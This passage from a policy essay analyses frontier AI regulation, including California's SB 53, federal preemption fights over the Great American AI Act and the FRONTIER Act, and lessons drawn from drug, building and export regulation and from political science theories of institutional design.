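| Penalties | Liability for harm or imminent threats | Up to $1 million per violation, including breaches of the developer's own plan |

SB 1047 would not have required prior government approval either. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, and the attorney general could have sued those who got it wrong.

In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied whether or not a model was used in a high-risk setting. Neither objection explains why he signed SB 53, which also covers only models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and applies regardless of setting. But Newsom had also asked for rules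 based on evidence, which he could arrange.

After the veto he convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court judge. Its June 2025 report recommended that developers disclose how they manage risks and what their tests find, that incident reporting be mandatory for companies and voluntary for users, and that the law protect employees who report dangers even when their employer has broken no law. It also advised the state to keep its thresholds up to date, but did not endorse any bill.

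Wiener wrote the findings into SB 53 the following month, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The Senate had passed an earlier, slimmer version 37–0. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final vote of 29–8 on the version with the new duties.

The report also made it easier for people to change sides. Li had publicly criticised SB 1047 in 2024, but she and the report's other two leaders welcomed SB 53 as a move towards their principle of "trust but verify" (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53*, 2025). Anthropic had given SB 1047 only lukewarm approval but endorsed SB 53. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024). Newsom did not need the whole industry's consent to sign SB 53, which the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other business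 groups opposed to the end.

The group's draft report argued that earlier action could have made the internet more secure. A review by the Internet Governance Project calls this bad history, because nobody in 1975 could have known what a global network would look like or which rules it would need. This is a good argument against writing detailed technical rules for future models, but a weaker one against incident reports and disclosure, which help most when nobody knows what will go wrong.

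### What the law has produced

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and its most visible result so far is paperwork. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, reports that xAI complies with the law through a bare framework that describes its precautions only in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. The penalties may even encourage vague frameworks, because a developer that can be fined for breaking its own plan has a reason to promise little.

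California's law has had more influence on other legislators. New York and Illinois have passed substantially identical disclosure rules, and Illinois added audits. Bullock found that the federal draft of June 2026 had copied some of California's provisions almost word for word. The state emergency services office's first summary of incidents isn't due until January 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell what developers have reported or whether the law has prevented any incidents.

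Updating the law will also be harder than its supporters had hoped. In the version described in their letter to legislators, the attorney general could change the definition of a large developer by regulation. The final law only requires the state's technology department to recommend changes each year, which take effect only if the legislature passes them. This seems inconsistent with Newsom's earlier veto message, in which he insisted that any framework keep pace with the technology.

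### Agencies that opponents help to design

In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), the political scientist Terry Moe attributes weak regulators to political compromise. People who want an agency rarely have enough votes to create it alone. Opponents who cannot stop the law bargain for limited powers, extra procedures and many chances to appeal, so that the agency will struggle. The supporters fear that their opponents will one day run the agency, so they add rigid rules to bind whoever is in charge. Together, these restrictions make the agency less effective than one designed only to do its job.

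One of Moe's examples is the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which Congress created in 1972. The law required the commission to invite outsiders, including industry groups, to draft its safety standards, and the commission produced very few standards in its early years.

SB 53 partly fits this account because it left out SB 1047's new board, audits and ban on dangerous releases. But if Moe's argument is right, concessions should win votes, and in California they often didn't. Wiener removed a planned regulatory division from SB 1047 in August 2024, but Newsom still vetoed the bill. The business groups kept opposing SB 53 after winning most of what they wanted. Moe's theory also doesn't easily explain why an expert report would add duties to a bill.

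### A 269-page draft goes to Congress

The main obstacle in Congress was preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. AI companies and the Trump administration wanted it, but at first they offered almost nothing in exchange. Adam Thierer, the critic of AI licensing, summed up the main objection in Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026): "you can't preempt something with nothing". In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. Republican leaders then left a similar measure out of the annual defence bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025). By March 2026 they hoped to attach preemption to bills on children's online safety, as PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* describes.

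The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published on June 4, finally offered federal oversight in exchange for limits on state regulation. States would lose for three years the power to regulate how companies develop AI models. Large developers would face federal audits and have to report incidents, and the government's testing centre would get a legal basis and more money. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan, a Democrat, wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support the bill.

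Bullock calls the draft a true compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". Industry groups disliked the audits, and two union presidents gave the preemption a "hard no", according to the Washington Examiner. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze.

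The dispute was partly about what the freeze would cover. The draft preempted state laws "specifically regulating" the development of a model, a phrase no earlier federal law had used to preempt state law. Bullock expects courts to look at a law's effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. Courts might likewise strike down a state law on chatbots and children if companies could obey it only by retraining their models. Bullock was more worried that the freeze would block laws states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, when the risks may be greater.

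Suppose a strong federal bill would prevent four dangerous releases and has a 10% chance of passing, while a weaker one would prevent one and has a 60% chance. The weaker bill would prevent more releases on average, 0.6 compared with 0.4. But if it also displaces state laws that would have prevented half a release, its average falls to 0.3. State laws are part of the default, so a designer has to subtract the benefits of any that a federal law would displace.

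### Eleven bills and one hard one

As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The sponsors split most of it into 11 bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved its share in July. None had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a recombined package in December.

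Splitting the draft let the research and education measures proceed without waiting for the argument over audits. But the FRONTIER Act leaves out the draft's funding for the testing centre, so Congress could now pass the safety rules without paying for the work. The regulator would then have new duties and little capacity to carry them out.

The FRONTIER Act also narrowed the preemption to disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. It left in place state rules that protect minors. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, quoted by Capitol Releases, welcomed the bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. This condition is sensible because the federal audits could not begin until the Commerce Department had licensed a verifier.

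Then Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a new version with "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The full text was still unpublished on November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

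A federal floor gives industry much less of what it lobbied for. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the figure mostly reflects CCIA's assumption about how much state laws slow adoption. But companies have a real interest in a single set of rules, which a floor would not give them because states could still set stricter ones.

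Democrats will still need to compromise after their victory. They will have at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, but most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and a full House needs 290 to override a presidential veto. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January must also start again. At a debate on December 1, a Republican state lawmaker, CCIA's president and a privacy advocate disagreed about preemption, but none expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

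### Does a crisis get prepared bills passed?

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) gives a more hopeful account than Moe's. Kingdon drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, and concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. Specialists may refine a proposal for years before anyone in power wants it. When a crisis or an election opens a "policy window", advocates attach their proposal to the problem getting attention. The window soon closes, so they rarely have time to draft one from scratch. For example, Senator Kefauver's drug bill had stalled before the alarm over thalidomide, and it became law in 1962.

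The events of spring 2026 fit Kingdon's account at first. Mythos gave Trahan a reason to join Obernolte, and California had already written and tested the wording of the disclosure rules. But the bill then stalled, even though its sponsors had text, a crisis and support from both parties. The White House had used the same opening to issue an executive order, and the Commerce Department used it to restrict Anthropic's models under export law. Officials who already have a legal power can act immediately, while a bill has to get through Congress. The issue did reach the agenda, which is mainly what Kingdon was explaining.

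California fits Kingdon's theory less well, because no AI disaster preceded SB 53. Newsom created his own opportunity by commissioning a report and waiting for it. That could count as a political window under the theory, but if any favourable moment counts, designers cannot use the theory to predict when the next window will open.

Moe's theory also explains only part of what happened in Congress. It explains why Trahan accepted broad preemption when Republicans controlled both chambers and withdrew the concession after her party won, but not why the bill grew stronger in some ways while bargaining continued. The July version cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, as *Congress moves at tech pace* notes, and let the Commerce Secretary halt a model in an emergency.

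Moe would also expect Democrats to limit the discretion of an administration they distrust. The June draft instead gave the Commerce Department broad power to write the rules, even though Bullock describes its secretary, Howard Lutnick, as generally sceptical about AI safety. Bullock thinks the power is worth having because the department could set a minimum quality for safety plans, which California cannot do, and because a later administration could use the power even if this one does not.

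### Is AI governance research too abstract?

Kingdon's account suggests that researchers should have bills ready before a crisis. A policy advocate argued in a series of LessWrong posts that most do not. The advocate considers most AI governance research too academic and abstract to influence lawmakers, and estimates that the field has at least three researchers for every advocate. Legislative staff are too busy to turn a list of considerations into a bill, so they choose proposals that someone has already worked out. Many good ideas therefore become "orphans" that nobody drafts or promotes.

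The series lists eleven proposals whose details are unfinished. In 2020, for example, researchers proposed that AI companies promise to share extreme profits with the public, but an advocate of the idea knew of nobody who had written the clause that a company would add to its charter. Supporters of compulsory insurance for AI developers had not decided how much cover to require or which harms to include.

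The best evidence in the series is what happened when the advocate's organisation wrote a model bill. Congressional staff kept asking which department would run the proposed office. Employees of the National Institute of Standards and Technology told the drafters that the institute was not a regulator and did not want to enforce AI safety rules, so the drafters concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new office. The Great American AI Act later took a similar approach by moving the testing centre out of the institute. Anyone writing the bill had to decide where the office would go, a problem that a literature review would probably have missed.

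Drafting is not enough, though. Congress did not pass the organisation's model bill, and it has not passed the far more detailed FRONTIER Act.

General research also influences policy more than the advocate allows. The California report contained no legislation, but SB 53 turned its recommendations into duties, and lawmakers in other states and in Congress then borrowed the bill's wording. Some of SB 53's requirements resemble items in Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, proposed that governments license private regulators to oversee AI companies, seven years before the FRONTIER Act proposed licensed verifiers.

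But someone has to turn this kind of research into law. In California, the governor had asked for the report, a senator was waiting for it, and three advocacy groups sponsored the bill. The advocate is therefore right that more people should do this work, but wrong to suggest that general ideas are of little use without immediate legislative text, because future bills will draw on those ideas.

### Which barriers a designer can lower

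Missing cost estimates are among the easiest problems to fix, because a designer can work out the staff, the budget and the responsible office before a legislator asks. California's Department of Justice expected SB 53 to require eight staff and about $2 million a year, and said it could not absorb the cost. The agency planning the state's public computing cluster asked for $2.5 million but could not break the figure down. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen warned that the federal draft would be "just words on paper" without people to enforce it.

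Clearer wording can also win support. Bullock thinks most of the AI safety community would have supported the June draft, or at least stayed neutral, if it had clearly preempted only state laws that served the same purpose as the new federal rules. Floor preemption also needs clear wording, because someone has to decide whether a state law that requires more audits but fewer incident reports is stricter than the federal one. The bill could say who decides and set a deadline.

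Wording cannot settle a dispute over who should have power. A technology company that wants one national rule and a state legislator who wants to go further disagree about floor preemption because they both understand it. Similarly, some incoming Democratic chairs have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take business away from their own committees, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. A designer can write a bill that fits within one committee's jurisdiction, but may have to leave out funding that another committee controls.

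A designer can do little about an opponent who rejects the whole idea. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill on safety plans and incident reports, and called the bill "unfixable". A state House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, has since unseated a state senator and plans to bring the bill back next session.

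## What a designer needs to know about existing regimes

A design that gets through a legislature still has to beat the default, and the LessWrong respondent thought this would take a great deal of knowledge about regimes that already do similar work. The table shows what that knowledge consists of by comparing four regimes that are already law with the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill.

| | Drugs (US) | High-rise buildings (England) | Exports (US) | High-risk AI (EU) | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
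|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated unit | A molecule for a stated use | A building, or work on one | A sale to a named buyer | An AI system with an intended purpose | A developer and its models |
| Trigger | Human trials, then sale | Construction, then occupation | A listed item, or a risky buyer or use | Sale or first use | Size of training run, revenue and spending |
| Burden of proof | Firm proves safety and benefit | Applicant shows compliance | Exporter, most heavily under presumed denial | Provider declares compliance; authority must find a breach | Government must justify a halt |
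| Source of evidence | Firm's trials, which the FDA reanalyses | Drawings and site inspections | Exporter's account, plus intelligence | Mostly the provider's own tests | Verifier's access to records, staff and systems |
| Review clock | 6 or 10 months after filing; silence blocks | 8 or 12 weeks; silence blocks, but a minister can decide | 90 days; silence blocks | None before sale | None before release; first halt lapses within 45 days |
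| Capacity | About 4,900 staff in the drug centre | 645 people, three quarters of them outsiders | 585 funded positions in 2024, with losses since | Late standards, authorities and assessors | No licensed verifiers yet |
| Sanction | No sale | No construction or occupation | No shipment; penalties | Fines, withdrawal or recall | Fines; emergency halt |
| Appeal | Superiors, hearing, courts | Review, then tribunal | Under Secretary; courts rarely | Courts | Hearing, then court |

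In the earlier inequality, the unit and the trigger largely determine $s$, the share of dangerous models that reach a reviewer. The evidence and the capacity determine $c$, the share of those that the reviewer catches.

### What the proposals left blank

Gary Marcus's call for an FDA-style review fills in almost none of these rows, while *Certified Safe* fills in nearly all of them. More reading about aircraft regulation would not have filled its remaining gaps, because nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of requirements for a safe model.

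Most of the other proposals lack something that an older regime could have supplied. The June executive order has no sanction. Gottheimer's bill lets a developer release its model if the NSA is late, much as drug law did before 1962. Anthropic's draft lets developers hire unlicensed evaluators, despite the record of paid auditors in other industries. These gaps don't prove ignorance, since the White House left out the sanction on purpose and Gottheimer may have thought a stricter deadline rule could not pass.

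Some designers had this knowledge and still ran into trouble. England's legislators acted on Judith Hackitt's diagnosis, but the new regulator relied on outside specialists who were in short supply. The EU had experience of regulating product safety but set a deadline that the standards bodies could not meet. The AI Diffusion Framework drew on long experience of export licensing but did not survive a change of administration.

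### Borrowing from another regime

Political scientists call this kind of borrowing policy transfer. Dolowitz and Marsh (2000), in *Learning from abroad*, describe it as using knowledge about policies, institutions or ideas from one political setting, past or present, to develop them in another. They give three reasons it fails. A transfer is uninformed if the borrower knows too little about how the original works, incomplete if the borrower leaves out something that made the original succeed, and inappropriate if the borrower ignores differences between the two settings.

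Britain's Child Support Agency opened in 1993 to collect money from absent parents, and its design drew on American practice, including Wisconsin's. Judges in Wisconsin could depart from the standard formula when it gave an unfair result. The British agency at first applied its own formula with very little discretion, and it drew many complaints.

All three faults appear in the AI cases. Kevin Hassett's comparison of the White House review with drug approval was uninformed, or at least careless. The EU's transfer was incomplete because it copied product-safety procedures without the data and tests behind them. The June letter to Anthropic was an inappropriate transfer because it applied a rule suited to engineers on a chip project to a service open to the public.

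These categories explain failures better than they predict them. After any failure, a critic can find something the borrower left out and call the transfer incomplete. Stone (2003) also points to many constraints on transfer and forms of resistance to it, so even a faithful copy can fail. The categories are more useful beforehand, if the designer has to identify what makes the original effective. For drug approval, it is probably the FDA's access to data on individual patients and each firm's need to seek approval for later drugs. A proposal that copies the application forms and fees but leaves out both of these would not work like the FDA.

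### Seventy agreements

In the 1960s the US Economic Development Administration tried to create permanent jobs for minorities in Oakland, California. It planned to pay for an aircraft hangar and a terminal, and a company that leased the terminal would expand and hire minority workers. As O'Toole (2011) recounts in *The EDA in Oakland*, the money was available, local people seemed willing and there was little open conflict, yet after several years almost nothing had happened.

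Pressman and Wildavsky (1984), in *Implementation*, a book that first appeared in 1973, blamed the number of people who had to agree. They counted 70 separate agreements. If each has a probability $p$ of success and all $n$ must succeed independently, the whole programme succeeds with probability $p^n$:

$$0.99^{70} \approx 0.49 \qquad 0.95^{70} \approx 0.03.$$

So a programme would almost always fail even if each step were 95% certain to succeed. Trade talks give some support to the idea that more parties make agreement harder. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) reports that 19 countries needed eight months to agree on tariff cuts in 1947, while 125 countries needed 91 months in the round that began in 1986. The later talks also covered more subjects, which accounts for some of the difference.

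Many programmes with dozens of steps succeed, although this arithmetic implies that almost all of them should fail. *Improbable Implementation* (Alexander 1989) found no empirical basis for the probabilities and concluded that the model fits only one special case. Small changes to its assumptions greatly change the result. If the 70 agreements are grouped into seven packages of ten, and each package has a 95% chance of being agreed as a whole, the programme succeeds 70% of the time. If every agreement is separate but each one that fails gets a second try, also with a 95% chance, the programme succeeds 84% of the time. However, an average of 3.5 agreements would need a second try, which would add more than ten months if each took three months and they ran one after another. English developers who correct and resubmit an invalid application are in much the same position.

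The model also assumes that every agreement is essential. Suppose each of the EU's 27 member states independently has a 95% chance of naming its AI authorities on time. There is only about a 25% chance that all of them will, but a missing authority in one country doesn't stop enforcement in another. But companies in every country were waiting for the same technical standards.

Dependence doesn't always help, either. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers need at least one licensed verifier. If five firms apply and each independently has an even chance of qualifying, there is a 97% chance that at least one will qualify. But all five need a licence from the Commerce Department, so they all fail if its leaders decide to license nobody.

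Research on implementation has since broadened, and *The thesis of incongruent implementation* (Hupe, 2011) describes growing interest in the variables that come between a government's intentions and its performance. Capacity is the most obvious of these in the table. If each of the three specialists on an English building application has an 80% chance of being free in a given week, all three are free only about half the time. A designer would learn more from finding the few people everyone else has to wait for than from counting every agreement.

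### The limits of deliberate design

In *The Limits of Design* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson objects more broadly to the common habit of explaining an institution by its effects, as if somebody had built it to produce them. He argues that designers may care mainly about the next election, may copy whatever looks respectable, and often fail to foresee what their rules will do. Later, circumstances change and other people take over the institution. A bad design may bankrupt a firm, but it can persist in a public agency, which has few competitors and whose rules will be defended by the people who have adapted to them.

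Congress built drug approval in pieces, often in response to a scandal, and nobody planned the FDA's present influence over clinical trials all at once. A designer who copies today's FDA is copying nearly 90 years of amendments, including some that no longer have a purpose and others that have useful effects nobody planned.

International agreements have had unintended effects too. Cihon and colleagues give the example of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which encouraged hydrofluorocarbons as replacements for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Hydrofluorocarbons are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took almost three decades to agree to cut them back.

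Cihon and colleagues warn that a weak central body can be worse than a patchwork of smaller ones, because it may block better efforts. They suggest clauses that make an agreement expire or reopen it for negotiation at set times. Their advice is meant for international bodies, but it also suits a national regulator whose subject changes every few months. However, each renewal gives the industry another chance to bargain over how its regulator works, as drug companies do over the FDA's fees.

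Old regimes are still worth studying despite Pierson's argument, because designers seem to control specific rules fairly well, though they control overall results much less well. The 1962 law ended approval by silence, and England stopped tower builders from choosing their own inspectors. Designers should therefore borrow specific rules and expect to correct them.

### Four tools and two tests

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, apply two tests to American proposals for regulating AI. A proposal is technically feasible if there are agreed technical methods for carrying it out, and institutionally feasible if the executive branch has the capacity to develop and enforce it. They mostly set aside whether Congress would pass a proposal, which Moe and Kingdon help to explain.

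Disclosure is harder than it looks because a law may demand information that developers cannot collect, and an agency needs experts to check what it receives. Registration requires developers to tell the government which models exist, but a size threshold for registering may not track risk. The main advantage of registration is that it identifies each model, which helps officials tell whether two incident reports concern the same one. Guha and colleagues also suggest that developers register their tests before running them, as drug companies register clinical trials. This would make it harder to report only the best results.

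Licensing general AI models is hard because a regulator needs standards before it knows how people will use them. Crash tests imitate common road accidents, but a general model has no typical use to imitate. Regulators already license AI for narrow uses, and the FDA had authorised more than 500 medical devices with AI by October 2022. Even for these uses, frequent updates cause problems, and a system that works in one hospital may do worse in another.

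Audits face both difficulties, and the auditor may not be independent. HireVue, which sells hiring software, advertised a civil rights audit that outsiders could read only after signing a confidentiality agreement. Its competitor Pymetrics framed the questions for its own auditors, and later lobbied for the New York City law that requires audits of such software. Guha and colleagues would put auditors under a public overseer like the one for auditors of company accounts. They cite evidence that the existing overseer's inspections have improved audits, although it still finds deficiencies at a high rate.

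The two tests sort the cases in the table quite well. England's problem was institutional, because engineers know how to assess a wall but the regulator had too few engineers. The EU lacked both finished standards and assessors. But the tests can make a proposal look more hopeless than it is. Many drug companies could not have met the 1962 standard of proof with the studies they were running. The law gave them a reason to run better ones, and the methods and the reviewers developed together. A requirement that nobody can meet today may be reasonable if it comes with money, a starting date that depends on progress, and something simpler to enforce in the meantime.

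### Do analogies mislead?

These comparisons help only if AI is enough like drugs or buildings. Scholars have argued most about the comparison with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it. Critics object that AI has uses across the economy, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware. Software is also harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead AI development, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger.

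Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two cases are not closely similar. It can supply concepts, such as deterrence. The differences can also show what will not work. For example, inspectors can track uranium but not software, which is a reason to monitor chips instead. A comparison can also make bold proposals respectable, since governments seriously discussed international control of atomic energy after 1945.

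To draw a warning from a past failure, a designer needs to know why it happened. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have handed dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. One study in the review concludes that the Soviet Union refused because the plan would have preserved American dominance. Another also points to Cold War tension, fears for sovereignty, secrecy and domestic politics. A fairer plan for AI might succeed if dominance was the main obstacle, but fairness would not be enough if rivalry and secrecy were. Nobody can settle which mattered most, because there is only one case to study.

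People who distrust analogies also use them. Guha and colleagues open with the alarm over synthetic biology around 2010, when commentators feared that amateurs would build viruses at home, but little came of it. The example is a fair warning against panic, but it doesn't show that later alarms are also false.

Comparing one row of the table at a time avoids much of the trouble. Justice Douglas's warning about deciding after the money is spent applies to both AI models and nuclear plants, even though they have almost nothing in common as objects. The comparison fails for the regulated unit, because a model can be copied quickly, unlike a power station.

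### Does AI need new forms of regulation?

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, thinks ordinary legal methods will not be enough to govern AI. AI developers lack the established science that guides drug trials, and most knowledge about the leading models stays inside the companies. Governments therefore leave the details to industry, which then decides how much risk the public should bear.

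Hadfield's answer, developed with Jack Clark, is a regulatory market. The government sets required outcomes, for example that a model must not make it easier for a terrorist to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. It then licenses several private regulators, which compete for developers' business and invent their own ways of achieving those outcomes. Each developer must stay in good standing with one of these regulators or face penalties, and a regulator that fails to deliver the outcomes can lose its licence. FINRA, which regulates brokers, is a partial precedent, but it has no competitors and the Securities and Exchange Commission does not judge it by outcomes.

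Competition would give private regulators a reason to invest in better tests. If there were several, the government could also close a bad one without leaving its clients unsupervised. Hadfield expects private regulators to be no more prone to capture than a public agency, because a regulator that loses its licence loses all its customers. That is too hopeful given how paid auditors and vehicle inspectors have behaved, unless the government is very likely to notice lax work.

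Whether the government would notice a lax regulator depends on how common the harm is. Officials can compare accident rates for self-driving cars because accidents are common. Suppose instead that the government requires the chance of a catastrophe to stay below 0.5% a year, and that a lax regulator's clients together run a risk of 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 95% at the permitted risk and 90% under the lax regulator, so a clean ten-year record would give the government almost no evidence of whether the limit was being met. It would have to judge the regulator's methods, which takes the science that Hadfield says is missing. Regulatory markets therefore look more promising for frequent, measurable harms than for the rare catastrophes that worry people most.

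Hadfield also proposes a national register of frontier models, which would be simpler to set up. Developers would tell the government in confidence how they trained a model, how they tested it and what they know about its risks. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model is on the register, as employers check a worker's right to work, so officials could halt sales by suspending an entry. The register would do little about a model that its developer only uses internally. Hadfield cites existing registers of vehicles, pesticides and companies as examples, and designing one for AI would still require somebody who knows how those work.

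### Repair or redesign?

The older regimes lend some support to Scher's worry that small improvements to existing AI regulation might do more good than a new design. Waiting times for drug reviews fell after Congress introduced user fees, and waiting times for new buildings in England fell after the regulator set up a unit for them. Small improvements are also easier to reverse than a new design.

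The best way to reduce a harm involving AI may be a rule that isn't about AI. Guha and colleagues advise policymakers to ask first whether the harm is specific to AI. If the worry is that a chatbot will help somebody make a virus, the government could inspect the laboratories that might produce it to order. Guha and colleagues questioned how much language models add to this risk, but they were judging the models of 2023, and current ones are far more capable. Closer control of laboratories would still help, wherever the attacker found the instructions.

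Repair is only possible where something already exists, however. No federal law in the United States requires a developer to show a frontier model to anyone before release, so there is no review to make faster or fairer. Drug law improved one amendment at a time, but often after people had died. For AI, it makes sense to repair the parts of the default that already work, such as incident reports, and to save new designs for the gaps. Putting an expiry date on "is informed" letters about AI models would be one small repair.

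### Rewriting one sentence

The rule "An agency shall approve frontier models before release", taken literally, obliges the agency to approve every model, because it includes no power to refuse. A designer proposing this rule would need to answer at least six questions.

1. What does the permission cover, and which changes need a new one?
2. What can a developer do with the model before the review?
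3. What must the developer show, and what can the agency check for itself?
4. What happens if the agency misses its deadline?
5. How many reviewers does the work take, and who else must act before it can start?
6. Who can overturn a decision, and how would they learn that it was wrong?

One set of answers would turn the sentence into something like this:

> A developer shall not release a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, or use it to automate AI research, until the Office has approved that version for stated uses. The developer shall submit a safety case and give the Office full access to the model. The Office shall repeat a sample of the tests and decide within 30 days. If it refuses, it shall name the requirement the model failed or the missing evidence. If it misses the deadline, the model stays blocked and a separate panel shall decide within 10 days. Changes that follow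 an approved plan need no new application. The Office shall publish its reasons, except for details that would help an attacker, and the developer may appeal to a court.

Most of these features come from the regimes in the table. Approval for stated uses and the repeated analysis come from drug regulation, the plan for changes from medical device regulation, and the escalation after a missed deadline from English building control. The restriction on internal use has weaker precedents, and inspectors would need access to the company to enforce it.

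Answering the fifth question requires a budget. Suppose the Office receives 24 models a year and each takes a team of ten four weeks to review. That makes 960 weeks of work, or about 22 reviewers who each work 44 weeks a year. But developers watch one another and tend to launch together. If four models arrive in the same week, the Office needs 40 reviewers. An Office staffed for the average would miss its deadline when the most companies were waiting. The panel also needs its own staff, or cases will queue there instead.

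The designer also has to say what happens to the default. If the Commerce Department can still send an is-informed letter the day after the Office approves a model, approval is worth much less to the developer. If the Department cannot, the Office needs an emergency power of its own.

The new version still lacks a list of the requirements a model must meet, and the author can't borrow one from an older regime. The author could start with a few requirements that testers can check, such as protection against theft and refusal to help with known pathogens, and let the Office add another whenever it publishes a test for it. The Office would then have to approve some models whose dangers nobody can yet measure. Letting it refuse on suspicion would avoid that, but developers would again have to guess what officials want.
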